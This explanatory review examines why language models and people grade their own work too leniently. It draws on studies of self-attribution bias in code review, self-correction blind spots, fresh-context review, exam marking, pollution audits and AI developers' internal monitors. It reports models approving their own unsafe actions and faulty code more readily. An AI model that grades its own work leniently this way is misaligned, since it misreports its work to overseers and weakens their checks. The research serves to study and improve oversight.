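The most closely related newer result is in *Beyond Refusal* (2026), where models repeatedly rewrote answers to remove sensitive information. GPT-5 often rated the improvement from these rewrites lower than smaller judges did, even though it had written some of them. This shows only that GPT-5 is a severe grader, and it could still be more lenient with its own work than with other models' work.

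### The same code in two places

A chat model receives a conversation as a series of turns, each labelled as the user's or its own. In March 2026, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used these labels to test whether apparent authorship matters. They studied ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and presented work to them in three ways:

- In the baseline, a user's message in a new conversation contains the work and asks for a rating.
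- In the previous-turn format, the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias when it rates an action more leniently because the conversation presents the action as its own. Unlike self-preference, this bias can be measured by having the model rate the same text twice, once presented as its own and once not.

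In one experiment, the models wrote fixes for real software bugs that a weaker model had failed to repair. The researchers ran the official tests to see which fixes worked and compared the results with the ratings. They report the AUROC (also called the AUC), which here is the chance that a working fix gets a higher rating than a broken one, with ties counting as half.

The AUROC was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The share of pairs ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 1% in the baseline to 8% and 11%, respectively.

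The AUROC fell because the ratings of broken fixes rose more than those of working ones. Adding one point to every rating would have left the AUROC unchanged. The bias here is worse than uniform leniency, which a developer could correct by subtracting a constant.

Models also gave lower risk ratings to unsafe code and unsafe actions that appeared to be their own. In one setting, they became five times as likely to approve an unsafe change. Some risk ratings rose sharply instead, but this was five to ten times less common.

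### What triggers the bias?

Telling a model in a new conversation that it wrote the code had little effect. Average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a 10-point scale across different statements about who wrote it. Ratings shifted more when the code appeared in the model's own turn. Adding "judge this as if a stranger had written it" to the conversation where the model wrote the code may therefore not remove the bias, although the study varied such statements only in new conversations.

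Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different amounts of hidden reasoning before it rated the safety of code, and more reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias either. That test covered one model and one task.

The comparison between the baseline and the previous-turn format is the cleanest because the same model rates the same work, and only the work's place in the conversation changes. The same-turn result is less clear. According to the methods section, the model wrote and rated the code in one reply, but according to the limitations section, the code came from runs in which nobody had asked for a rating. If the rated code differed between formats, that difference could explain some of the fall to 0.89, so the previous-turn figure of 0.92 is safer.

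Khullar and colleagues also report that the AUROC stayed at 0.99 when the rated code came from another model, even in the formats that made it look like the rater's own. The paper is again inconsistent, this time about which model did the rating. In the text, Claude Sonnet 4 is the rater throughout, but in a figure caption, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude rates GPT-5's. If the rater changed, the difference in AUROC might arise simply because GPT-5 is worse at judging code.

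A wider experiment avoids this problem. Each model rated code from every model in both the baseline and the previous-turn format, and the researchers calculated how far each rater's scores moved between the two. The shift was largest when a model rated its own code. Neither a harsher rater nor worse code can explain this result, because each comparison used the same rater and the same code.

The bias therefore seems to depend on both the text and its place in the conversation. The text may be familiar to the model that wrote it, as in the self-preference experiments. But in one set of risky computer tasks, ratings shifted even though none of the models had produced the actions, so the text's place in the conversation can sometimes be enough. For essays by other writers, the paper's summary describes mostly lenient shifts, but its ranking labels seven out of ten models as harsher on work presented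 as their own, so that result is too unclear to count either way.

### Why tests on other people's work are too optimistic

Developers usually test a grader on a fixed set of examples, because they can label the examples once and reuse them for every model. If the model being tested didn't write those examples, the test will miss much of its self-attribution bias.

Suppose a company plans to let a coding assistant approve its own fixes if it rates them 7 or higher. It tests the assistant on broken fixes written by people. The ratings are normally distributed, with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.5, so about 2% of the broken fixes pass. Once in use, the assistant has the same model and instructions but rates its own broken fixes 1.5 points higher on average, so about 16% pass, about seven times the rate the test predicted.

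A fair test would have the assistant write its own fixes, establish by other means which ones work, and then ask the assistant to rate them in the format the company will use. Asking for the rating as a follow-up question in the same conversation produces the bias, but Khullar and colleagues note that developers may be tempted to do it. This format is easy to program, and it costs less because the system can reuse its processing of the earlier conversation.

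### Correcting an error only when someone else makes it

A lenient rating might mean that a model missed an error, or that it noticed the error and took it less seriously. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied whether models correct an error at all, and placed the same one either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply. One error was as simple as "1 + 1 = 3". The measure compares how often the model then reached the right answer:

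$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{\text{accuracy after an error in its own reply}}{\text{accuracy after the same error in the user's message}}$$

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its recovery rate when errors are in its own reply instead of the user's message. For example, a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

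The models often had the knowledge they needed. When Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error, the blind spot shrank by 89.3% on average. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely include corrections. Training one small model on 5,306 reasoning examples with corrections cut its blind spot by 76%.

However, the two conditions differ in more than apparent authorship. A model that receives a message containing a question and a wrong answer is expected to respond to that answer, while a model that has just finished a reply can stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the effect of the speaker's role from the effect of position in the conversation.

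Tests with planted errors also exaggerate how much a new conversation would help a model catch real ones. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected and moved them into a user's message, where the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch many of the rest, since whatever caused a real mistake can also keep a model from noticing it on review.

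Tsui found that models trained to reason at length had a small blind spot, or even a negative one. This is consistent with the finding that more reasoning did not eliminate self-attribution bias. Tsui tested whether a model changes course before giving its final answer, which reasoning gives it more chances to do, while Khullar and colleagues tested how it rates finished work.

### Does a new conversation fix the problem?

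The obvious remedy is fresh-context review, in which the same model reviews the work in a new conversation. Some companies already use it. *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production* (2026) describes a tool at GA technologies whose AI reviewers start without the history of the conversation in which a developer and an AI assistant wrote the code.

*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the remedy on 30 Korean texts, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the texts and reviewed them under four conditions. The F1 score combines the share of planted errors that a review finds with the share of its complaints that match one.

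| Review by Claude Opus 4.6 | Planted errors found | Complaints that match | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Same conversation, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New conversation, with the original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New conversation, work only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

A review in a new conversation was significantly better than a *second* review in the original conversation, but not significantly better than a single review there. The first version of Song's paper had claimed it was better than both. The advantage over a single review came from the first of three runs, and it disappeared when Song averaged the runs and excluded one with unreliable records.

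Even the surviving result is weak evidence. Claude wrote its reviews in English in the new conversations and in Korean in the old ones, but the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. The errors also came from separate sessions, so Claude wasn't reviewing mistakes it had made by accident.

These results can fit with the clear effect that Khullar and colleagues found, because they measured ratings while Song counted the errors the reviewer found. A new conversation may make a model less lenient about the weaknesses it finds without helping it find more.

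In *Articulate but Wrong*, Reddy, Lolla and Sanku (2026) had 11 models convert short programs from Python 2, an old version of the programming language, to Python 3. Some programs contained traps. For example, dividing 5 by 2 gives 2 in Python 2 but 2.5 in Python 3, so a program that keeps the same instruction will run normally but return a different number.

The models changed the program's results in 262 of 660 conversions of programs with such traps. In a separate request, each model then judged whether the old and new programs behaved the same way, without being told that it had written the new one. The models approved 83 of their 262 faulty conversions, or 32%.

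The models varied widely around the average. Six approved none of their errors, while the other five approved 83 of their 139, or 60%. One model approved all of its faulty conversions. In one answer, it correctly explained that the two versions of Python handle division differently, then concluded that the behaviour was unchanged.

The six models with no wrong approvals may not be good reviewers, because a model that rejects everything will also catch all its errors. The paper doesn't report how often the models rejected correct conversions. The researchers also didn't ask for reviews in the original conversation, so the experiment can't show how much using a new conversation helped.

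Stricter instructions can make a judge too harsh. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that more elaborate prompts can make models criticise correct code more often. Another approach is to make the judge produce its own answer first. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), this cut the rate at which a judge accepted wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. But it can't help much if the judge repeats the original mistake. For example, a model that has learned the wrong rule for division will probably predict the same wrong result that its program produces.

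### When does self-review help?

Self-review can improve work even without new information. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the same 116 programming problems. A reviewer then received each problem and draft in a new request and wrote a final program without being able to run code. The researchers used hidden tests to check the drafts and the final programs.

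| Writer | Reviewer | Drafts that passed | Final programs that passed | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failed drafts and broke 6 working ones. Luck on a second attempt is unlikely to explain the gain. If the reviewer had ignored the drafts and solved every problem again with the same skill, it would have broken about as many programs as it fixed.

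Claude gained nothing from reviewing its own drafts. It took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write a draft, and Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already made most of the checks a reviewer could make. If so, self-review is useful mainly when the first attempt was hasty. The experiment covers only two models and short, self-contained problems.

The last row shows that a more independent reviewer isn't always better. GPT-5.5 was the weaker programmer and broke more of Claude's programs than it fixed. The instructions may be partly responsible, because they required the reviewer to submit a complete program every time instead of first deciding whether the draft needed changes.

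A capable second model can still find errors that the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, reused the 30 pieces with planted errors. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, both in new conversations, together found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Claude found 42.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 found almost as many errors as the mixed pair, so much of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. The result also uses the run in which Claude's own reviews found the most errors, and the records have the same weaknesses as before.

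When Claude reviewed twice in new conversations, both reviews found, on average, 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. This overlap was 60% when one of the reviews took place in the old conversation, and 46% between Claude and GPT-5.4. Song therefore sees no clear sign that the new conversation changed *which* errors Claude found.

### Tests and other outside information

Self-review becomes much more useful when the model gets information it couldn't work out from its own draft. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey, reported that even strong models often failed to detect their mistakes. Models from 2025 could often fix a mistake once it was pointed out. In *RefineBench* (2025), which scores answers against checklists, no model passed 32% when improving its answers unaided. With feedback on what to fix, Claude Opus 4.1 reached 94.3% within three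 rounds. Such feedback reveals much of what the checklist requires, so the high score mainly shows that finding the problem was harder than fixing it.

For code, a test can supply the missing information. Xiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to repair their programs after seeing the results of running them. They also cite a study by Olausson's team, which found only modest gains when models repaired their own code, because their feedback on it was poor. Feedback from a stronger model or a person helped more.

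In the Python experiment, running both programs on 5 and 2 would have produced 2 and 2.5 and exposed the error, regardless of what the model wrote about division. But a test only checks the cases it contains. If the model also writes the test, it may enter 2.5 as the correct result, and its mistake will pass.

### Conditions, effects and strength of evidence

| Condition | Effect | Strength of evidence |
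|---|---|---|
| Judge and author share a conversation over several revisions | GPT-3.5's scores rose while human scores stalled or fell; GPT-4 showed a smaller gap | Moderate for these old models, no direct repeat on newer ones |
| Work appears as the model's own earlier reply | Broken code gets higher ratings; AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.92 | Fairly strong: same work in both formats and ten models, but simple tasks |
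| A new conversation states that the model wrote the work | Ratings typically change by less than half a point out of 10 | Moderate: one study |
| Model reasons for longer before rating finished work | No consistent change | Weak: one model and one task |
| Error is in the model's own reply instead of the user's message | Blind spot of 64.5% in models without reasoning training, little or none in reasoning models | Strong for planted errors; much smaller effect shown for real ones |
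| Same model reviews in a new conversation | More severe ratings, but no clear gain in errors found over a single review in the old conversation | Fairly strong for ratings, weak for finding errors |
| Model has learned a wrong rule and reviews in a new conversation | Models approved 32% of their faulty programs, ranging from 0% to 100% | Moderate: 11 models, but no false-alarm rates |
| Model reviews and rewrites its own code without running it | GPT-5.5 gained 12.9 points, Claude Opus 4.7 gained none | Moderate: one set of problems and two models |
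| Model learns what is wrong from feedback or a test | Some models fix nearly everything when told what to fix | Strong for explicit feedback, moderate for test results |

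## When do people and organisations grade their own work too leniently?

Language models tend to rate an action more leniently when it appears to be their own. People may do this too, because they know what they meant to write, but they can also have money, a reputation or a pupil's future at stake. They do not always realise that the grade they give is too high.

### How well do people judge their own work?

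*Validity of Self-Evaluation of Ability* (Mabe and West, 1982) combined 55 studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with a measure of their performance, and found an average correlation of 0.29. *Student Self-Assessment in Higher Education* (Falchikov and Boud, 1989) compared the marks students gave themselves with their teachers' marks and found an average correlation of 0.39. Some of the disagreement must come from the teachers, since experts who grade the same work don't agree closely either.

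Mabe and West found that self-ratings were more accurate when people expected somebody to check the ratings against a measure of performance, had rated themselves before, had been promised anonymity or had to compare themselves with others. In the student studies, self-assigned marks were closer to the teachers' marks in advanced courses and in science.

A survey of authors at NeurIPS 2021 gives better evidence of leniency than correlations do, because correlations don't measure it. Communications of the ACM reports that researchers asked authors to estimate the chance that the conference would accept their paper, and told them that it had accepted about 21% of papers over the previous four years. The median estimate was 70%, but the conference accepted 25.8% of papers.

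The difference between a median and an average can't fully explain this gap. If half of the estimates were 70% or higher, the average was at least 35%, even if everybody else answered zero. The authors were therefore too optimistic as a group, unless those who replied had written much better papers than those who didn't. Authors invited to review for the conference were better calibrated, but they also overestimated their chances.

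The authors' rankings of their papers look less biased. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had rated the rejected one higher about a third of the time. Co-authors disagreed about as often over which of their joint papers was better. Some authors thought more highly of their paper after reading the first reviews, including over 30% of those whose paper the conference later rejected.

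### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

The Regents examinations are New York State's school-leaving exams. Pupils need 65 out of 100 in each of five core subjects for the standard diploma. For some years, 55 was enough for a lower-level diploma. Until 2012, teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, analysed 1.6 million core exams that pupils in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. With honest marking, the number of pupils at each score should change smoothly, so about as many should get 64 as 65. Instead, far too few scores fell just below the pass marks and far too many fell at or just above them.

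To measure this bunching, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the number of exams at each score, leaving out the scores around the pass marks. The curve gave them an estimate, $\hat F_s$, of the share of exams that should have had each score $s$ near a pass mark. They compared this with the actual share, $F_s$, and averaged the shortage below the mark and the surplus above it:

$$\text{share manipulated} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\sum_{\text{just below}} (\hat F_s - F_s) + \sum_{\text{at or just above}} (F_s - \hat F_s)\right]$$

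Suppose the curve predicts 1,000 exams with scores from 60 to 64 and 200 with a score of 65, but there are actually 600 of each. Then there are 400 fewer exams than predicted below 65 and 400 more at 65, so teachers probably raised 400 scores to 65. That is a third of the 1,200 exams in this range.

By this measure, teachers lifted about 93,000 core exams over a pass mark, or 5.7% of the total. They lifted 44% of the exams in the range around a pass mark. The practice was widespread, with rates from 24% at the school in the 10th percentile to 56% at the school in the 90th.

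The correction of honest mistakes seems unlikely to explain this pattern, although the rules did require schools to mark maths and science exams a second time if they scored from 60 to 64. Honest corrections should lower some scores as well as raise others, and there is no reason for them to stop exactly at 65.

The English exams provide a test of this explanation. One extra point on an essay usually added four points to the final score, enough to lift a score of 61 to 64 to the pass mark of 65 or above, but a 60 only to 64. If teachers had been correcting harsh marks wherever they found them, some exams would have moved from 60 to 64 and partly refilled the gap there. But the gap at 64 was, if anything, larger than the gaps at 61 to 63. The state also ran high-stakes tests for younger pupils and marked those centrally, and their scores showed no bunching at the pass marks.

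In February 2011, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* reported on the suspicious scores. The state banned re-scoring that May, and later ordered that teachers stop marking their own pupils' exams. New York City tried central marking at some schools in 2012 and extended it to all schools in 2013. The table shows the share of exams in the range around 65 whose scores teachers raised.

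| June exams | Marking rules | Schools with central marking in 2012 | Other schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Own school marks, with re-scoring | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| 2011 | Own school marks, no re-scoring | 17.2% | 13.0% |
| 2012 | Central marking at the first group only | 0.4% | 12.3% |
| 2013 | Central marking everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

Newspaper coverage may have contributed to the fall in 2011, along with the new rule. The comparison in 2012 is cleaner, because both groups of schools had the same publicity and were under the same ban. Nobody assigned schools to central marking at random, but Dee and colleagues found no major differences between the groups. They can't say whether central marking would have been enough without the ban on re-scoring.

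The lenient marks helped some pupils and harmed others. The researchers compared pupils before and after the reforms, and estimate that a manipulated pass raised a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points. Most pupils who narrowly failed after the reforms retook the exam, and some then scored well above the pass mark. A pupil with a manipulated pass had less reason to go back and learn the material.

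### Factories that paid their own auditors

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chooses and pays its auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement.

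The experiment covered 473 factories around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, had new audit rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the auditor's readings again, without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
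- In the second year, the fee depended on how close the auditor's readings were to the engineers' readings. It ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The other factories kept the old system, and towards the end of the second year the researchers had engineers check some of those too. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where the engineers found only 19%.

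An honest auditor's readings would also bunch below a limit if factories cleaned up just enough to comply, so bunching alone would not have proved false reporting. The second set of measurements ruled out that explanation.

Many auditors probably did not take all the readings. Factories under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, and most of the factories made textiles.

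Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 28.8 percentage points more readings as compliant than the engineers found. The reform reduced this excess by 23.4 points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more violations at factories with the new rules, so the reform must have changed how firms behaved, not just which firms did the work.

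More truthful reports also led to less pollution. Six months after the last audits, pollution at the factories with the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Much of this difference came from a few very dirty factories, and when Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the difference shrank to 0.11. They believe the extreme readings were real, because those factories had a history of violations.

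The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Most of the improvement came from the worst polluters, which makes sense given how the regulator used its powers. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit, so a factory risked little by honestly reporting a small violation.

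The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect the fee, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own. But no group of factories had the other changes without the bonus in the second year, so the evidence for its separate effect is weaker than the evidence for the whole package.

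### What makes lenient grading likely?

Graders can have a non-financial stake in the result. In New York, a randomised experiment offered some schools up to $3,000 per staff member for meeting targets that included exam results. Teachers at those schools raised the scores on 41% of the exams around the pass marks, compared with 44% at schools without the offer. The practice was also common before the state and the city began to rate schools by their exam results. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. The auditors in Gujarat did have a commercial reason to be lenient, since a reputation for strictness could lose them customers.

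Graders who know the threshold also know which cases need help, and how much. Only the Regents graders had the charts that converted raw points into final scores, so pupils couldn't have aimed for exactly 65. Discretion makes the help easier to give, because finding another point in an essay is easier to excuse than changing a wrong answer to a right one. Scores on a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions still bunched at the pass marks, but much less than on similar exams with open questions.

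Gujarat already had rules against cosy relationships between auditors and factories before the experiment. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw its licence for a false report. These rules did little while factories could still choose a lenient auditor and almost nobody checked the readings.

Grading work a second time only helps if the second grader is independent and can move the score either way. New York required a second marking in maths and science, but colleagues at the same school did it, and only for exams that scored just below the pass mark. This gave failing pupils another chance to pass but left undeserved passes unchecked. In Gujarat, outsiders re-measured a random sample of the auditors' readings. Tentative evidence suggests that auditors working under the old system also became more accurate at a factory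 after an engineer had checked one of their reports there.

### Deliberate leniency and honest bias

The teachers and many of the auditors must have known they were being too lenient. A teacher who sincerely overrated pupils would have no reason to stop helping them once their scores reached 65, and an audit firm that misread its instruments by mistake would do so under both systems.

Most of the NeurIPS authors were probably biased but honest, since they had no obvious reason to give researchers an inflated estimate. Telling them the usual acceptance rate did not bring their estimates close to it.

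Honest bias is harder to find in a set of scores because it doesn't necessarily cluster around a threshold. If every Regents grader had added two points to every exam, the whole distribution of scores would have shifted upward and stayed smooth. The bunching method would have detected nothing, and Dee and colleagues acknowledge that it measures only the extra manipulation around the pass marks.

A bonus for accuracy or the threat of a check can make a dishonest grader report what they already know. These incentives do less for graders who believe their own scores, although expecting a check was associated with more accurate self-ratings in Mabe and West's review. Deliberate and sincere leniency can also occur together. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Bazerman's team suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved with a client can't stay impartial even if they want to. The Gujarat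 experiment isn't a clean test of that idea, because assigning auditors at random also weakened their ties to the factories.

### AI developers that grade with their own models

AI developers meet several of these conditions when they evaluate their own models. They have a commercial stake in the result, choose the grader, and often set the threshold themselves. If the grader is one of their own models, it may be unintentionally biased towards its own work, even if everyone at the company wants an accurate answer.

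On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development is done by its model Claude. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the index's scale, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

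Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The company based the index on internal records, including Slack messages, and disclosed that its own models did the rating.

The line between AL3 and AL4 leaves the rater a lot of discretion. Suppose an engineer describes a bug in two sentences, Claude writes the fix, and the engineer asks for one change. Whether the rater decides that Claude led the task depends on how much they think the engineer's comment mattered. A model that overvalues its own contribution would choose AL4 too often. The records may not show who led the task, especially if Claude wrote some of them.

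A constant bias of this kind probably can't explain most of the increase if Anthropic rated both months the same way. Suppose half of the work in February was at AL3 and the rater wrongly rated 10% of that work as AL4. The February figure would have been at least 5%, but it was below 1%. A bias that grew over the period is harder to rule out, because many more tasks may have been close to the line between the two levels by August, and a lenient rater makes more mistakes there. The sharp rise is therefore more credible than the exact figure of 26%.

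It is also unclear whether a high or a low figure would serve Anthropic better. A high figure advertises Claude and supports the company's argument that the public should worry about the pace of AI development, while a low one would reassure people who fear losing control of AI. Outsiders could check the ratings by having people, or models from other companies, rate a random sample of the same records. Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic thinks other developers could produce the same index and have third parties validate it.

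The company also published figures on how it monitors its AI agents, models that carry out tasks with some independence. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

A low rate of blocked actions can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. Human reviews can reveal false alarms among the most serious cases, but they can't show how much the monitor misses. To find that out, people would have to read some transcripts it did not flag, as the engineers in Gujarat checked readings that nobody had complained about.

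### When employees are the graders

A developer's own staff can also have a stake in the result. In a February 2026 report on the risks of its models, Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that most of Anthropic's tests of how well its models work on their own had become saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to show their limits. A survey of staff who used the model therefore became important evidence.

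METR, an outside research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed this part of the report and judged in May that it did not adequately support the report's conclusion (METR, 2026). METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the small sample, the wording and coarseness of the questions, and earlier research in which people gave poorly calibrated answers to similar surveys. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it completely.

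METR also noted that one respondent had never directly answered a question the argument relied on: whether Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of being able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report to make this clear.

This doesn't show that Anthropic's staff were lenient, and they may well have been right that the model couldn't replace a researcher. But they worked for the company that wanted to use and sell the model, and could probably guess which answers would cause the company trouble. Even an honest survey under those conditions can have the same bias as the NeurIPS authors' estimates.

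### Evaluators inside the company

In an essay on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. Five days later, Anthropic repeated its plan. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the evaluators would come from several organisations and have access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to what employees have. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also said AI companies should rely on independent evaluators and advisers.

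Such access would address one of METR's complaints about the February report, that Anthropic had summarised evidence its argument depended on. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the survey answers or the Slack messages and rate them again. Outsiders who see only what a company chooses to publish can find weak arguments, as METR did, but will struggle to detect errors in the numbers.

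But access alone does not make an evaluator independent. Under the old system, the auditors in Gujarat could already visit the factories and take samples, yet they reported false readings. The reform changed who chose them, who paid them and who checked their work. If an AI company chooses its evaluators, pays them and decides whether to invite them back, they will have some of the same reasons to be lenient. Working beside the company's staff for months may also give them an unintentional bias in its favour, and a bonus for accuracy would not remove it.

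## How can a shared grader be checked and corrected?

An outside evaluator inside an AI company will sometimes have to decide whether a higher score reflects better work. Researchers who study school tests know this problem well, because many US states reward or punish schools for their pupils' results. They usually check with an audit test, a second test of the same subject that pupils haven't been prepared for. Scores should rise on both tests if pupils have learned more maths, but will hardly change on the audit test if they have mostly learned how to take the first one.

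### How scores rise faster than knowledge

In the 1990s, Kentucky used a new state test, KIRIS, to judge its schools, and could put a school's entire staff on probation for poor results. Scores rose every year. Education Week (1998) reported that researchers had asked why some other tests, such as the ACT college-entrance exam, did not show the same gains. In *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*, Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) found that teachers credited the first gains at their schools much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to better knowledge or skills.

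Daniel Koretz wrote in Education Week (2008) that some of the most serious known cases of score inflation came from Kentucky. The test was based on the state's own teaching standards, so matching a test to the curriculum doesn't prevent inflation. His *Alignment, High Stakes, and the Inflation of Test Scores* (2005) makes the same argument at length.

Suppose a maths curriculum has ten topics and pupils know half of each. The test has room for only five topics and covers the same five every year. Teachers shift lessons towards these topics until pupils know 70% of the tested ones and 40% of the others. The test score rises from 50 to 70, but knowledge of the whole curriculum rises only from 50 to 55. Every question on the test is fair, but the score is inflated because teachers can predict which topics it will cover.

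### Two tests in Texas

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the Texas state test with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which is given to samples of pupils across the country. Pupils in Texas had to pass the state test to graduate, and the scores affected the evaluation of teachers and principals. Teachers gave the test to their own pupils. The state published the questions afterwards and wrote similar ones for the next year. NAEP had no consequences for anyone who took or gave it.

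The two tests use different scales, so the researchers divided each gain by the standard deviation of the scores. Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders gained 0.31 standard deviations in reading on the state test and 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils gained up to 0.49 on the state test, while pupils of colour gained 0.15 on NAEP. The NAEP gains were close to gains nationwide.

The state test also appeared to show black pupils catching up with white pupils. On NAEP, however, the gap had widened slightly, and by 1998 it was about twice the gap on the state test. A test that overstates one group's progress more than another's can't be used to compare them.

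Some of the progress was real. Fourth-grade pupils in Texas gained 0.25 to 0.43 standard deviations in maths on NAEP, clearly more than pupils nationally, although they gained even more on the state test.

The difference between the tests doesn't prove that NAEP was accurate, because the two may cover different skills. Pupils may also try less hard when a test has no consequences, but this would affect the *gain* only if their effort changed over the four years.

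Klein and his colleagues also gave three other tests to about 2,000 pupils at 20 Texas schools, a few weeks after the state test. Schools' average maths scores on the state test correlated at 0.85 with their average reading scores on the same test, but at only 0.02 with their average scores on another maths test. The three outside tests correlated with one another at 0.71 to 0.88. With only 20 schools, the true correlation between the two maths tests could be as high as about 0.45, which would still be low. The schools were all in one part of Texas, and the researchers were reluctant to draw conclusions from this sample.

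Other states have had the same problem, often on a smaller scale. Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) cite an earlier study by Ho in which gains on state tests exceeded NAEP gains by an average of 0.08 standard deviations over two years across 26 states. At that rate the gap would be 0.16 after four years, close to the 0.18 for white pupils in Texas and about half the largest gap there.

### Using a held-out grader as the audit

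A held-out grader, whose scores and comments played no part in producing or selecting the work, can be used to check an AI judge, as NAEP was used to check the Texas test. Both graders score the work from before and after the revision or training, and the team compares the two gains. In the *AppliedScientist* experiment, for example, the first AI reviewer's scores rose by 1.16 points and the second's by 0.65, so 56% of the gain carried over if both used the scale in the same way. Any bias that the two graders share makes this figure too high.

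The team has to audit the score gain itself, because a judge that was accurate before training may not be accurate afterwards. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) argues that traditional methods of validating a test are inadequate for this purpose.

A grader also stops being held out when people act on its scores. If a developer stops training when the scores Claude gives are at their peak, Claude has helped to select the model, and the model's peak score will be a little too high. The developer needs new test questions, and preferably another grader, for the final score.

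### Having every judge grade every author

A held-out grader shows how much of a gain carries over, but not whether a judge favours its own work. For that, a team can use a crossed design, in which every judge grades the work of every author model and people grade the same work without knowing who wrote it. Suppose models A and B each answer the same questions, and both then grade all the answers:

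| | Answers by A | Answers by B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Judge B | 66 | 64 | 2 |

Both judges score A's answers higher, so it might seem that only judge A favours its own work. But A's answers may simply be better. Subtracting one difference from the other removes this possibility:

$$(80 - 72) - (66 - 64) = 6$$

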